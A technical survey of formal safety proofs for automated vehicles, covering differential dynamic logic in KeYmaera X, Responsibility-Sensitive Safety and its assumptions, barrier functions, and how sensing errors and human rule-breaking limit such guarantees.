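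The 2024 paper has no theorem about progress to accompany Theorem 1, because no vehicle can see enough of the road network to count the others on a circuit. But its vehicles don't need a connection to a coordinator. The Runtime's guarantee depends on every vehicle on the map reporting its position and accepting its allocation, so it would suit a warehouse or a closed site better than a public road. Bozga and Sifakis simulated the coordinated system with 5 and 18 vehicles, and suggest that separate Runtimes could each control access to one junction.

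## Continuous motion between decisions

A car travels at 20 m/s towards the path of a lorry crossing the road, and its controller decides once a second. At one decision the car is 10 m short of the lorry's path, and at the next it is 10 m beyond it. Neither state is a collision, but the car may have hit the lorry in between. An induction that covers only the states at the decisions would miss such a collision.

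Bozga and Sifakis exclude this with Lemma 5, which relies on free space. A more general method is to model the motion itself, treating the vehicle as a *hybrid system*, one with both discrete decisions and continuous motion. *Differential dynamic logic* (dL) is a logic for stating and proving properties of such systems, and KeYmaera X is a prover for it.

### Reading a dL formula

In dL, a small program describes everything the system can do. These are its main parts:

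| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v := * | Give v any value |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true, and otherwise discard this run |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Run α any number of times, including none |
| {x′ = v & Q} | Let x change at the rate v for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| [α] P | P is true after every run of α |
| ⟨α⟩ P | P is true after at least one run of α |

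Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a deliberately unrealistic car. It has a position p, which must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The safety claim is

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})*] p > 0.

Suppose T is positive and the car starts at a positive position. In each control cycle, the controller picks any velocity that would leave the car at a positive position after T seconds, a clock t resets to zero, and the car moves at that velocity for any length of time up to T. After any number of cycles, the car's position is still positive.

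Because the car can move for "any length of time up to T", some runs of the program end between decisions. The square brackets require p > 0 after every run, so the formula covers every moment of the journey. It also covers a controller that decides at irregular intervals, as long as no interval exceeds T.

The formula also allows many different controllers. At p = 1 m with T = 0.1 seconds, the controller may choose any velocity above −10 m/s, and one proof covers every controller that respects this limit.

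### Loops and differential equations

To prove a formula of the form init → [α*] safe, the user supplies a condition J and applies the *loop-invariant rule*, which has three premises:

- init → J
- J → [α] J
- J → safe

These are the three premises an induction must prove, where the induction step is one pass through the loop. For the simple car, J is p > 0 and T > 0, so the first and third premises are immediate. The second requires p to be positive at every moment of the motion.

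One way to prove this is to solve the differential equation, which gives the car's position after t seconds as p + tv. This position lies between p, which is positive by J, and p + Tv, which is positive by the controller's test, so it stays positive throughout.

Many equations of motion have no convenient solution. A prover can avoid solving them by using a *differential invariant*, a condition that is true when the motion starts and that the motion preserves. The rates of change are enough to prove that the motion preserves it. Ishii gives a small example in which a particle starts at (1, 0) and circles the origin, possibly drifting inwards, according to x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy. The controller may choose any u that is not positive, and the goal is to prove that x² + y² never exceeds 1. The rate of change of x² + y² is 2x(ux + y) + 2y(−x + uy), which simplifies to 2u(x² + y²). Since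 u is never positive, x² + y² never rises above its starting value of 1.

For vehicles that steer, the usual equations use the sine and cosine of the heading. Mitsch and colleagues point out that arithmetic with these functions is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine whether each formula is true. They instead store the heading of a ground robot as two numbers, dx and dy, which change at the rates −ω·dy and ω·dx when the robot turns at the rate ω. The condition dx² + dy² = 1 is a differential invariant because both sides have a rate of change of zero. Another differential invariant is that the robot stays inside a square centered on its last position, with half the side length equal to the distance it has driven since.

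With these facts, Mitsch and colleagues prove that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle on any sequence of arcs. The loop invariant is the familiar condition that the distance to the obstacle exceeds the stopping distance. Using a square instead of a circle simplifies the arithmetic, but the robot may have to stay up to 41% further than necessary from an obstacle that lies diagonally.

### A safety controller for any driving algorithm

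The in-lane driving model of Selvaraj and colleagues has two controllers. The *nominal controller* requests an acceleration and may use any algorithm, including a learned one. The *safety controller* passes the request on if that is safe and otherwise brakes fully. A separate component supplies the critical position, which may be a stop line or a point behind another vehicle.

The car has position x and speed v, and the critical position is x꜀. The guarantee is x ≥ x꜀ → v = 0, which means that the car is standing still if it is at or beyond the critical position. The program is a loop of three parts, (env; ctrl; plant)*.

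- *env* chooses any critical position at least the stopping distance ahead, and any request within the nominal controller's limits.
- *ctrl* is the safety controller.
- *plant* moves the car for up to T seconds, and the car may not reverse.

The loop invariant is x꜀ − x ≥ v²/(2b), where b is the deceleration under full braking. This is the braking invariant B(v) ≤ F applied to a car in continuous motion. Because *env* can produce any request within the limits, the proof does not depend on how the nominal controller works.

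In Model 1, the safety controller accepts a request only if the distance to the critical position is at least

vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/2b,

where A is the greatest acceleration the nominal controller can request. This is the RSS minimum distance behind a stationary leader, with T as the response time. For the earlier car at 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 seconds, it is again 54.35 m, while the invariant needs only 40 m. Between those distances, Model 1 brakes fully even if the nominal controller has asked to brake gently.

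Model 3 is more permissive, because it uses the acceleration that the nominal controller actually requested in place of A. Model 5 works with decelerations. It calculates how hard the car would have to brake after the coming period, and intervenes if that is more than the nominal controller could manage by itself. If the nominal controller can brake at up to 3 m/s², the three models accept a request at these distances:

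| Request at 20 m/s | Model 1 | Model 3 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 54.35 m | 54.35 m | 83.75 m |
| Coast | 54.35 m | 50 m | 76.7 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 54.35 m | 43.85 m | 66.7 m |

Selvaraj and colleagues prove in KeYmaera X that Model 3 never needs a longer distance than the other two models, for every speed, request and set of limits the models allow. The proof uses only arithmetic and needs no loop invariant. They conclude that Model 3 performs best because it intervenes latest. Judging by this is reasonable if every intervention is an emergency stop. But they also prove that the safety controller may brake at any rate between the required rate and full braking, so an earlier intervention could be more comfortable.

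Models 2 and 4 extend Models 1 and 3 to a critical speed above zero, which the car must not exceed at the critical position. They therefore cover speed limits as well as stops.

### A decision that is safe at both ends

The first formula Selvaraj and colleagues tried for Model 3 was wrong, and the mistake shows why the model has to include continuous motion. They took the formula from Model 1 and replaced A with the requested acceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 2 m/s and is 0.45 m from the critical position. The nominal controller requests braking at 4 m/s², full braking is 5 m/s², and the period is one second. The formula gives a minimum distance of 2 − 2 + (−2)²/10 = 0.4 m, which is less than 0.45 m, so the safety controller accepts the request.

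The car actually needs 0.5 m to stop at 4 m/s², and it crosses the critical position at about 0.6 m/s. The formula doesn't show this because it applies the deceleration for the whole second. The calculated motion has the car stop after half a second, reverse, and return to where it started by the end of the second, so its final position appears safe.

KeYmaera X does not accept the formula, because the program includes runs that end before the one-second period is over. The correct version has a separate case for requests that would stop the car within the period. It accepts such a request only if the stopping distance, v² divided by twice the requested deceleration, fits within the remaining distance.

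Selvaraj and colleagues also warn that the wrong formula becomes provable if the modeller inserts the test ?(t = T) after the motion, so that only full periods count. The car in the example stops after half a second and may not reverse, so it has no run that lasts a full second. The test therefore discards the runs in which the car crosses the line.

### RSS in KeYmaera X

The proof of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety described earlier was a written argument. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) use KeYmaera X to prove the rules for two cars in one lane. In their model, the response time ρ is the longest time between two decisions. If the gap is at least the RSS minimum distance, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. If the gap is smaller, the follower must brake at b or harder.

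Their loop invariant is simpler than the condition the written proof needed. It requires that the follower is behind the leader, and that the point where the follower would stop under its gentlest permitted braking is not beyond the point where the leader would stop under its hardest. It needs no timer, because each decision allows for a whole period of bad behaviour.

For the two cars at 30 m/s in the earlier RSS example, the invariant requires a gap of 33.75 m. The follower may drive freely only when the gap is above the RSS minimum of 58.35 m. At gaps between these two values, it has to brake, and the invariant holds.

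The equations do not allow negative speeds, so in dL no time can pass while a stopped car's acceleration is negative. The model would then leave out everything the other car did afterwards. Strauss and Mitsch avoid this by letting a stopped car set its acceleration to zero. Prebet and colleagues do the same in a later highway model, which has one car ahead or behind and allows the controlled car's reaction time and braking to vary within bounds during the journey.

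For cars heading towards each other, Strauss and Mitsch prove a corresponding theorem in which both cars have to brake. They leave sideways motion as an open problem. The invariants do not carry over directly, because a car can change its sideways direction without stopping first.

They also prove that the minimum distances are *optimal*, meaning that if the cars start any closer, there is a run in which they collide even though the follower makes the proper response. The claim uses ⟨α⟩ instead of [α] because it requires only one such run. In the example, if the gap is 10 cm too short, the follower can hit the stationary leader at 1 m/s.

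This optimality applies only to the worst case assumed in the formula. A follower that checks the acceleration it has actually chosen, as in Model 3, can stay closer.

### Two lanes and a traffic light

In *Safe Intersections*, Loos and Platzer give a machine-checked proof that cars neither run a red light nor collide at a crossing of two lanes, with one car and one light on each. They used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

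In Bozga and Sifakis's model the yellow time is fixed and the car has to plan around it. Here the light adapts to the car. It receives the car's position and speed at least every ε seconds, and it may change from yellow to red only if the car has already passed or is further away than

v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(½Aε² + vε),

where A and B are the car's greatest acceleration and its braking. This is the distance the car needs if it notices the yellow light as late as possible and accelerates until then. For a car at 50 km/h with A = 2.5 m/s², B = 3.4 m/s² and updates every 0.1 seconds, it comes to 30.8 m. A light may turn green only when the other one is red.

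For a single lane, the loop invariant is that the car's speed is between zero and the speed limit and that, if the light is red, the car has either passed it or can stop before it. The proof has 4,142 nodes, and a person had to supply 9 of the steps.

For two lanes, Loos and Platzer split the claim into three parts because each needs a different invariant. Two parts state that neither car is at the crossing while its light is red. Their proofs have 178,539 and 170,210 nodes and took 443 and 378 manual steps. The third part, that at least one light is always red, was proved automatically with 91,112 nodes. Adding the second lane made the whole proof about a hundred times as large.

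Together the three parts rule out a collision, since a car whose light is red is never at the crossing. But the model treats the crossing and each car as single points. A real car that passes the light just before it turns red is still in the junction when the other direction gets green, and the model doesn't make the second light wait. An engineer would have to add an all-red time, like the one in Bozga and Sifakis's condition. Loos and Platzer list the length of cars among their future work. Their cars also brake for any red or yellow light ahead, however far away, which is safe but would make traffic on a long road very slow.

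### Caltech's Alice

In the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles, Caltech's vehicle Alice had to turn left while merging into traffic. It got stuck in the middle of an intersection, stuttering, and almost collided. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of field tests had not revealed the fault.

Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, trace the problem to the interaction of three components, each working as designed. The planner produced a path with a sharp left turn. To protect the steering, the controller limited how fast it could turn the wheels at low speed, so Alice drifted off the path. The obstacle-avoidance system then slowed the vehicle because it was too far from its path, which restricted the steering again.

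They prove invariants for such systems without solving the differential equations. For each edge of the proposed set of states, the engineer marks a region C of states that lie well inside that edge, and then checks four conditions:

- After a decision made outside C, the motion at the edge does not point outwards.
- Every state in C is at least some distance c from the edge.
- After a decision made in C, the state changes at no more than some rate r.
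- The time between decisions is at most c/r.

Either the last decision already turns the system back at the edge, or the system cannot get there before the controller decides again.

Their simplest example is a quantity that should stay near 1. The controller checks it every 0.1 seconds and makes it fall at a rate of 1 per second if it is above 1, and rise at the same rate otherwise. The proposed invariant is that the quantity stays between 0.9 and 1.1. For the upper edge, C runs from 0.9 to 1. After a decision above 1, the quantity is falling. After a decision in C, it may be rising, but it needs at least 0.1 seconds to reach 1.1, and by then the next decision is due. The lower edge works the same way. An automatic solver also found a looser invariant for this system, from 0.8 to 1.2.

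For Alice, a limit on the distance from the path is not inductive by itself, since a vehicle at the limit may be pointing away from the path. The invariant also restricts the steering command and keeps the speed within a range, because Alice cannot turn enough at very low speeds. The proof requires the planner to put a long enough straight segment before each sharp turn so that the vehicle can settle onto its path. It also requires that braking begin only above a certain speed and not last too long. Alice does not hit obstacles if the planned paths stay far enough from them.

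The two requirements conflict because allowing sharper turns means that braking may begin only at higher speeds. The team had permitted both sharp turns and braking at low speed. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues conclude that the design was sound but the parameters were badly chosen. In simulation, Alice completes a sharp left turn when the path meets their condition, and the stuttering returns when it does not.

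### Barrier functions

Control engineers use a similar condition at the edge of a set to choose the vehicle's inputs while it drives. A *barrier function* h assigns each state a number that is zero or positive in the permitted set and negative outside it. If h never decreases where it equals zero, the system cannot leave the set, given some technical conditions that differ between versions. h is a *control barrier function* if the controller always has an input that limits how fast h can fall, usually to k × h per second for some constant k.

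For a car approaching a wall, h can be the margin F − v²/2b. Under an acceleration a, this margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), so the controller must choose

a ≤ b(kh/v − 1).

With k = 1, b = 5 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may coast when the margin is 20 m. At 5 m it must brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder, and at zero it must brake fully. The braking increases gradually as the margin shrinks, whereas Selvaraj and colleagues' safety controller switches from no intervention to full braking.

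The condition has to hold at every moment. A controller that applies it only when making decisions needs extra margin for the time between them, just as Alice's proof needed a limit on that time. Selvaraj and colleagues consider constructing the function the method's main limitation, and compare it with their own difficulty in finding invariants.

### What the prover checks

KeYmaera X uses the axioms of dL to reduce a formula to real arithmetic. A small core of the program checks every application of an axiom, so a bug in the much larger part that searches for proofs cannot produce a false theorem. An external solver (the Wolfram Engine in Ishii's case) handles the arithmetic, and the result depends on that solver being correct.

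A procedure can decide any such arithmetic formula, but it can be far too slow. Strauss and Mitsch found that it did not finish in reasonable time on the formulas for RSS, so they had to break them into smaller lemmas that match the terms of the safe distance with the terms of the motion. People often have to find the invariants as well, as Selvaraj and colleagues did for all five of their models.

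KeYmaera X proves the formula in its input file, but the modeller has to make sure that it is the right formula. In the published text of *Slow Down, Move Over*, two small errors change the meaning. The printed invariant uses the follower's speed where it should use the leader's. The printed proper response lacks a minus sign, so a moving leader would have to accelerate whenever the gap is unsafe. The explanation in the appendix is correct, but a proof of the printed program would not cover a leader that brakes, and KeYmaera X would not detect the mistake.

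Every test in the program is also an assumption, because it discards the runs that fail it. In Selvaraj and colleagues' model, the test in *env* discards any critical position closer than the stopping distance, so the theorem does not apply when a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car that needs 40 m to stop. The equations also assume that the car carries out the safety controller's request exactly and immediately.

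Selvaraj and colleagues turn these assumptions into requirements for the rest of the vehicle. The nominal controller must keep its requests within the stated limits, the component that assesses the situation must supply each critical position while the car still has room to stop, and the vehicle control must deliver the commanded acceleration. They see this as a practical benefit of the proof, because developers would otherwise have to guess which requirements matter. For instance, the assumption that the car does not roll backwards means that the system may not drive on steep and slippery roads.

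## Assumptions about other road users

A car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with other vehicles close ahead, behind and on both sides. If they close in, the car cannot avoid a collision by braking, accelerating or steering. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example to show that absolute safety, a guarantee that a vehicle's actions will never lead to an accident, is impossible in traffic. A rule against entering this situation would keep the car parked, because every motorway with more than two lanes leads to it.

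No proof can therefore establish that a car on a public road will never be in a collision. RSS aims for two weaker claims:

- The car never causes a collision.
- If all road users follow the rules, nobody collides. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia".

One bad driver affects these claims differently. If somebody runs a red light and hits the car from the side, the car still has not caused a collision. But if anybody runs a red light during a journey, the utopia claim does not apply to that journey. Bozga and Sifakis's Theorem 1 is a utopia claim because it requires every vehicle to follow their policies.

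In RSS, when road users can see one another, two vehicles can collide only if at least one of them failed to make its proper response. If all road users make their proper responses, there are no collisions, an outcome known as "utopia".

### The duty of care

The idea of responsibility in RSS comes from the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case. Drivers assume a reasonable worst case for what others will do, because they could not drive at all if they had to prepare for everything physically possible. RSS defines this worst case numerically.

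Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their interpretation of the law to match how people understand the law, to let the car drive usefully, and to be simple enough to verify. Some interpretations would be safe but useless. For example, if careful driving meant never making anyone else change speed or direction, the car could change lanes only into very large gaps, and in most societies it would hold up traffic.

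RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

| Rule | How RSS makes it precise |
|---|---|
| Do not hit the car in front | A minimum distance, and a duty to brake when the gap is shorter |
| Do not cut in recklessly | A minimum sideways gap, wide enough for both cars to move towards each other during the response time and then stop doing so |
| Right of way is given, not taken | Priority for one route over another, though a car with priority must still brake for a vehicle in its way if it has the distance |
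| Be careful where visibility is limited | Limits on the speeds that a driver must expect of hidden road users |
| Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another | A duty to take evasive action when another road user fails to respond properly |

Under the right-of-way rule, a driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction, even though that car's light is red.

RSS also assumes limits on how pedestrians move. In one example, a person standing on a residential street accelerates at up to 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, covering at most 50 cm. A car must be able to stop before it comes within 50 cm of that person. This distance assumes that the pedestrian also reacts within half a second, so someone who walks into the road without looking goes further.

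### Conditions and responses

In Hasuo's general form of such rules, a *safety rule* consists of a condition and a proper response. The condition may refer only to present values, such as positions and speeds, so the car can check it immediately. The response is a way of driving that usually ends with the car stopped. If the condition is true when the car begins the response, the response must not lead to a collision. For a car following another, the condition is that the gap exceeds the RSS minimum distance, and the response is the braking described earlier.

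A car complies with a set of rules if, at every moment, either the condition of some rule holds or the car is carrying out a response that it began while that rule's condition held. Hasuo proves that a car that complies never collides, provided that other road users behave as the rules assume. Compliance generalises the condition that held throughout the RSS induction.

Hasuo adds that the response must also respect the five common-sense rules, because other drivers rely on them. A car that swerves to avoid hitting the one ahead, for example, might cut in recklessly on a car in the next lane. The rules therefore act as a contract in which each vehicle assumes that the others follow them and guarantees that it will too. Hasuo also excludes freak events, such as a comet that hits the car in front and stops it instantly.

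### Several neighbours at once

RSS compares the car with each neighbour separately, and obeying the lowest of the resulting upper limits on acceleration satisfies them all. But the car must also not brake harder than c while the vehicle behind it is too close. With b = 5 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², a car that is too close to the vehicles both ahead and behind may brake at any rate from 5 to 8 m/s². Such a rate always exists because b is smaller than c.

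Sideways limits combine in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only if both the gap along the road and the sideways gap are too short, and the response depends on which became too short last. If one car was behind the other, the rear car brakes, and if they were side by side, they stop moving towards each other. A car with neighbours drifting in from both sides meets its duty to each by keeping its sideways position in the lane.

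These duties are compatible because each response refers to the car's own route. If a car instead had to steer away from each nearby vehicle, a car between two others would have to steer both left and right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided such definitions, even for parking lots, which have no lanes. Considering each neighbour separately also saves computation, because the car does not have to consider every combination of their movements.

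The follower's proof assumes limits only on the leader's braking and reversing, so it holds even if the leader is speeding or has just run a red light. However, a leader that crashes into something stops much faster than its brakes would allow, so an accident further ahead can violate the follower's braking assumption.

### A leader that brakes harder than assumed

In the earlier RSS example, both cars drive at 30 m/s and the follower keeps the minimum gap of 58.35 m, on the assumption that the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 45 m rather than 56.25 m, so the follower has 58.35 + 45 = 103.35 m in which to stop. In the worst case that RSS allows, the follower needs 114.6 m, which is 11.25 m too many, and it hits the stationary leader at 38 km/h.

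A rate of 10 m/s² is not far-fetched. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it themselves in an example about a car on a highway.

The follower can still avoid the collision if it brakes at 5.7 m/s² or harder after its response time, instead of the minimum of 5 m/s². RSS requires it to do so under the rule about avoiding accidents, because the leader has broken its duty not to exceed c. But RSS cannot guarantee that evasive action is possible. A heavily loaded lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s² would have to steer around the leader, and there may be no room.

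Under RSS, the leader is responsible for this collision. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle's departure from its proper response benefits other road users. Suppose the leader braked at 10 m/s² to save a child who had run into the road. RSS caps even evasive braking at c, so the leader would still be responsible for the collision behind it.

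### Compliance in later proofs

Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, split the utopia claim into a lemma and an assumption. They prove the lemma that no collision happens if all vehicles comply with the rules, and they assume that all vehicles do comply. This keeps the inner workings of the vehicles out of the mathematics.

Their example is a car turning across the path of an oncoming car while both have a green light, a case that Bozga and Sifakis's traffic-light policy does not cover. The turning car responds by stopping as quickly as possible. A program works backwards from the possible outcomes to find a condition on the two cars' positions and speeds under which this response is safe. The oncoming car may speed up or slow down until the turning car enters the area where their lanes cross, and must then start braking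 within the response time. The program covers all these possibilities by tracking the fastest and the slowest oncoming car that the rules allow.

Haydon and colleagues tested the condition on 2,916 combinations of positions and speeds, with eight different behaviours of the oncoming car for each. None of the 2,296 combinations that met the condition led to a collision. Of the other 620 combinations, 558 led to a collision in at least one run and 62 did not, so the condition rarely gave a false alarm. The simulations support the lemma, but the oncoming car always braked once it detected the turning car in its way, and they do not test whether real drivers would do the same.

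Haydon and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because the rules are simple enough for regulators to impose as standards, and software can enforce them on automated vehicles. They add that pedestrians have to follow only mild rules, such as not jumping onto a highway, which law and social pressure already enforce. The argument is more convincing for automated cars than for human drivers. The simulations used a response time of 0.3 seconds, whereas Rizaldi's check of recorded traffic used one second.

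*Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, by Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, presents a proof in Isabelle/HOL that lists compliance among its assumptions under the name "competent drivers". It models each car as a process that repeatedly chooses any acceleration its driving strategy permits. It also assumes that all cars follow the same strategy, stay in their lanes, and have access to one another's exact positions and speeds. The proof uses the same inductive invariant as Strauss and Mitsch, and it took 700 lines to prove that invariant.

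Crisafulli and colleagues report errors in the original written proof of RSS. They object to the argument that two braking cars cannot have collided during an interval if the front car is ahead at both its beginning and its end. The rear car could have passed through the front car and dropped back again. The worst-case argument described earlier does not have this problem, because it compares the cars at every moment. The theorem itself survives, and Crisafulli and colleagues also prove three variants of it:

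- For a row of any number of cars, the proof needs only about 100 more lines.
- In a version they call RSS+, the minimum gap depends on the acceleration the follower has chosen, as in Selvaraj and colleagues' Model 3. A follower that coasts during the response time then needs only the 48.75 m that Rizaldi's check requires in the earlier example.
- For cars side by side, the proof distinguishes 64 cases, because a car can drift left as well as right, while a car in the other proofs never reverses. The edges of the road can be treated as two more cars that never move.

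Jeon and Mitra assume much less about the other drivers. Their model includes one ego vehicle and at most five neighbours, however many cars are on the road. The neighbours may appear, disappear and change position and speed more freely than real cars could. Because the proof covers all this behaviour, it does not depend on how the other drivers make decisions.

The remaining three assumptions are that cars change lanes only if they leave safe distances ahead and behind, that they do so instantaneously, and that nobody hits the ego vehicle from behind. Jeon and Mitra say that these assumptions are sufficient for their proof but may not be necessary for a real system. The model does not cover a car that cuts in 40 m ahead when the ego vehicle needs 58.35 m. It also excludes rear-end collisions caused by others, so the theorem shows only that the ego vehicle does not cause a collision.

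### How often drivers break the rules

Recorded traffic shows how realistic these assumptions are. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, measured how many road users exceeded certain thresholds in four large data sets. These are the results for the parts of the data used to train prediction models:

| Data set | Faster than 14 m/s | Accelerating or braking at more than 6 m/s² | Less than 2 seconds from a collision |
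|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | 4.48% | 9.57% | 0.05% |
| nuPlan | 1.32% | 1.32% | 0.00% |
| Argoverse 2 | 6.32% | 11.66% | 0.42% |
| DeepUrban | 3.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Many of the accelerations above the 6 m/s² threshold are probably measurement errors. Some vehicles in the Lyft data appear to travel at almost 100 m/s. The DeepUrban data, recorded by drones, is much less noisy than data from sensors on cars and contains almost no accelerations above the threshold. The speed threshold is the same on every road, so some drivers who exceeded it may have been within the local limit. Because the acceleration threshold is 6 m/s², the table does not show how often drivers brake harder than the 8 m/s² in the RSS example.

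Violations at traffic lights are easier to identify. *SinD 2.0* (2026) collects drone recordings from intersections with traffic lights in several Chinese cities. At the worst site for each offence, 18.06% of motor vehicles ran a red light, 52.86% of motor vehicles crossed a solid line before the intersection, and 41.71% of non-motorised road users ran a red light. At the second-worst site for motor vehicles running red lights, the rate was 14.04%.

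A single vehicle that runs a red light violates the assumptions of Theorem 1 and of Loos and Platzer's proof for two crossing lanes. *SinD 2.0* concludes that an automated vehicle in mixed urban traffic cannot assume that others follow the rules.

### Choosing the limits

RSS can allow for worse behaviour if the engineer changes its parameters, but this makes the car more cautious. The table shows how the assumed limit c affects the minimum gap in the earlier example, and what happens in the worst case if the leader in fact brakes at 10 m/s²:

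| Assumed limit c | Minimum gap at 30 m/s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 39.6 m | Collision at 62 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 58.35 m | Collision at 38 km/h |
| 10 m/s² | 69.6 m | The follower just stops in time |
| None | 114.6 m | The follower stops with room to spare |

Even 58.35 m is more than many drivers leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers at this speed commonly keep much less than 45 m. If a car keeps the full distance, others will often move into the gap, and the car must then brake to restore it.

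In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. They compare these distances with the gap needed at the physical limit, where both cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can. At that limit, two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes need almost no gap. RSS therefore treats many situations as dangerous even though a collision is still avoidable. Ruan and colleagues consider this desirable for a safety guarantee but unhelpful for generating difficult test scenarios, which is their goal.

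Experiments with *SanDRA* show a similar trade-off in simulated highway traffic. Planning for everything other vehicles might do produced larger gaps than planning for their most likely behaviour, but often caused unnecessary braking. Adding formal traffic rules to the check led to more emergency braking and shorter distances travelled in dense traffic. Even so, the planner that combined the rules with the full range of behaviour drove the longest without collisions or violations.

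Estimating the parameters from the traffic around the car can reduce the caution. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how vehicles will move, infers limits on their acceleration and braking from their recent movements. This suits prediction but is a weak basis for a guarantee, because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes may still brake hard in an emergency, and the recent movements don't show how hard.

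Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. The leader must brake no harder than c, and the follower relies on that limit, so both cars must use the same value. Suppose one manufacturer's cars assume that leaders brake at no more than 6 m/s², while another's allow themselves 8 m/s². At 30 m/s, the first manufacturer's car is allowed to follow the other's at 39.6 m. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s², the follower can hit it at 49 km/h, although each car has obeyed its own version of the rules. A public value would prevent this. It could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads, and Hasuo suggests that it could also vary between countries and between urban and rural roads.

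Human drivers will still brake as hard as they see fit, so in mixed traffic a public value mainly determines who is responsible for a collision. Responsibility can depend heavily on the details of the standard, as Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated vehicles to provoke collisions with an automated car, and held the car responsible if a careful and competent driver would have avoided the collision. They used three models of such a driver: one from a United Nations regulation, one from Japan, and RSS.

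The automated car was responsible for 88.7% of the collisions under the UN model, 79.7% under the Japanese model and 97.1% under RSS. These percentages do not describe real accidents, because Xiao and colleagues trained the other vehicles to cause avoidable collisions. The car was responsible under all three models in 73.8% of the collisions and under none of them in 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, responsibility depended on the choice of model.

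## Assumptions about sensing, visibility and brakes

The proofs assume that the stopping distance B(v) and the free distance F are correct. But F comes from sensors that make mistakes and cannot see through fog, and B(v) depends on how well the tyres grip the road. A car can therefore hit something even when every driver around it obeys the rules.

### Measurement errors

Mitsch and colleagues add a position sensor to their model of a ground robot. The controller decides from the sensor's reading, which may differ from the true position by up to a fixed limit. They prove that the robot never hits anything while it is moving, provided the controller adds this limit to the distance it requires from obstacles.

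A car that travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and decides every half second needs 50 m to coast until its next decision and then stop. If its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 m, the controller may coast only when the reading is at least 51 m, because the true distance is then at least 50 m. When no other choice passes the test, the controller brakes fully, which preserves the invariant regardless of the reading.

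The controller's test includes the extra metre, while the invariant still refers to the true distance. A condition on the reading, such as "the reading is at least B(v) plus 1 m", would not be inductive, because the sensor may read 1 m too long at one decision and 1 m too short at the next. The reading can then fall by 2 m more than the car has driven. The errors do not build up, because each decision uses a new reading.

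The faster the car goes, the more an error in measured speed adds to its stopping distance. If the true speed may be 0.5 m/s above the reading, a car whose speedometer shows 20 m/s must allow 42 m for stopping instead of 40 m, and one whose speedometer shows 30 m/s must allow 93 m instead of 90 m. Mitsch and colleagues prove that it is enough to calculate with the highest speed the reading allows.

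Both theorems assume that the error has a firm limit, but a normally distributed error has no limit. An engineer can choose one, such as two standard deviations, but Mitsch and colleagues point out that the theorem then gives only a probability of safety. With ten independent readings a second, a normally distributed error would exceed two standard deviations in the dangerous direction about once every four seconds.

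### Missed objects

Suppose a car can see 100 m ahead and a broken-down van stands 30 m away. If the sensors detect the van but misjudge its distance by 1 m, the safety margin covers the error. If they miss the van, the controller uses a free distance of 100 m, which is 70 m too long. A margin that covered every such miss would have to be as long as the car's view, so the car could never start moving.

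If the sensors miss a van, Lemma 1 of Bozga and Sifakis's proof fails. The van is missing from the driving configuration, so the car's free space runs through it, even though the controller calculates that I₁ and I₂ hold. If the sensors detect the van a moment later, the lead obstacle in the configuration is suddenly closer to the car, and Lemma 6 fails too.

The speed control function is also undefined if a sensor falsely reports an object 10 m ahead of a car that needs 40 m to stop. The car then needs a separate rule, presumably to brake as hard as it can, and the driver behind would have to react to an unnecessary emergency stop.

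Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect every object. Their target is one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. Suppose each of two systems makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 32,000. If the mistakes are independent, both systems will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

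Engineers can measure a rate of one in 32,000 on recorded data, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that their design needs around 100,000 hours of it. Engineers can reuse the recordings after changing the sensing software, because what the sensors pick up depends little on the car's decisions. Multiplying the error rates of two sensing systems assumes that their errors are independent, but heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. The second system then adds much less protection than the multiplication implies.

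### The edge of sight

The car's sensors cannot detect a vehicle hidden beyond a bend. Bozga and Sifakis therefore place an imaginary vehicle at the edge of sight and treat it as an ordinary obstacle, so the car must always be able to stop behind it. With braking of 3.4 m/s², a car that can see 100 m ahead may drive at up to 94 km/h, and one that can see 50 m at up to 66 km/h, less a small allowance for the decision period.

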